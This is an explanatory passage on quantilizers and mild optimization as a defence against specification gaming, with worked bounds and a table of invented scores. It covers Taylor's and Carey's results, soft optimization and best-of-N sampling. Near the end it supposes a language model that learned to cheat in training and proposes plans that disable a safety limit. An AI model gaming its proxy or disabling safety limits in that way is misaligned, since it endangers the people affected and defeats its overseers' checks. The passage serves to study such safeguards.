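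A **quantilizer**, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks the actions in a chosen distribution by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q (the top 1% if q = 0.01). No action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was in the chosen distribution, so expected harm of any kind is at most 1/q times what it would be under that distribution. A quantilizer can therefore make any target at most log2(1/q) bits less narrow, which is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01.

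Suppose actions have hidden costs that the proxy ignores, and that these average k under the chosen distribution. The quantilizer's true performance is then at least its average proxy score minus k/q. With k = 0.2 and some invented scores, the guarantee looks like this:

| q | Average proxy score | Highest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 50 | 0.2 | 49.8 |
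| 0.1 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| 0.001 | 95 | 200 | −105 |

Moderate optimization gives the best guarantee. At q = 0.001, the proxy score is higher still, but the guarantee is far worse than that of plain imitation.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) extends Taylor's results and finds that the guarantee depends on how the proxy is wrong. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the proxy can overestimate true performance without limit but can't underestimate it by more than a fixed amount. If errors in both directions are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee, because rare disasters in the chosen distribution could be masked by equally rare successes.

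Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer tasks, using human play as the chosen distribution. On all three tasks, they outperformed agents that just maximised the proxy. But they clearly beat imitation only at making a simulated one-legged robot hop, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car out of a valley and at video pinball, although pinball was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. Carey notes that the theory didn't strictly apply to these quantilizers, because they learned from only a sample of human play and could only approximate the ideal method.

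The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen suggests setting the amount of optimization by a method he calls soft optimization. Developers first test how accurate the proxy is on ordinary plans. The agent then chooses the distribution over plans with the best worst-case result across all possible true utility functions consistent with that accuracy. A more accurate proxy therefore allows more optimization. The optimal distribution is often, but not always, a quantilizer.

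### What the limit leaves to the chosen distribution

Best-of-N sampling, a common way to improve a language model's answers, generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The chance that the chosen answer belongs to any given set is at most N times the chance for a single answer, so in this respect it resembles a quantilizer with q = 1/N. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound on how far best-of-N sampling departs from the original model, measured by relative entropy. The bound is log2 N − 1.44 × (1 − 1/N) bits, which is 8.6 bits for 1,024 answers. The paper also studies a softer version that usually, but not always, keeps a high-scoring answer, and finds that it helps most when the proxy is poor.

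A limit on relative entropy protects less than a limit on how much any probability can grow, because relative entropy is an average. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of 2^(-30), or about one in a billion, under the original distribution. Raising that probability to 10% and scaling everything else down to match gives a relative entropy of only 2.5 bits. A quantilizer with log2(1/q) = 2.5 could raise the catastrophe's probability to no more than about six in a billion.

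Even a quantilizer's limit can fail if it applies to each step separately. If an agent picks from the better half of its options at every step, each choice supplies at most 1 bit. But after 100 steps, a sequence of actions could be 2^100 times as probable as under the original distribution. The limit has to apply to whole plans, which are much harder to sample and rank than single steps.

All these methods rely on catastrophes being rare in the chosen distribution. Suppose human engineers propose ways to prevent blackouts, and one plan in 100,000 would disable a vital safety limit. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make such plans at most 100 times more likely, so it would choose one at most once in 1,000 times. Now suppose the plans come from a language model that learned to cheat in training, and one in 50 disables the safety limit. Multiplying by 100 gives an upper bound of 2, but a probability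 can't exceed 1 anyway, so the quantilizer might choose a dangerous plan every time.

The same arithmetic limits how much good a quantilizer can do. If only one in 2^100 of the engineers' plans would propose a cure for some disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has less than one chance in 2^93 of choosing it. A designer who wants results that people would almost never think of has to start from a distribution in which those results are more common, and can't assume that catastrophes will be as rare in that distribution as they are among human plans.

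The chosen distribution is part of the AI, so developers can sample from it and look for dangerous plans. But they would need to check about three billion samples and find no catastrophic plans to be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in a billion is catastrophic. They would also have to be able to recognise a catastrophic plan.
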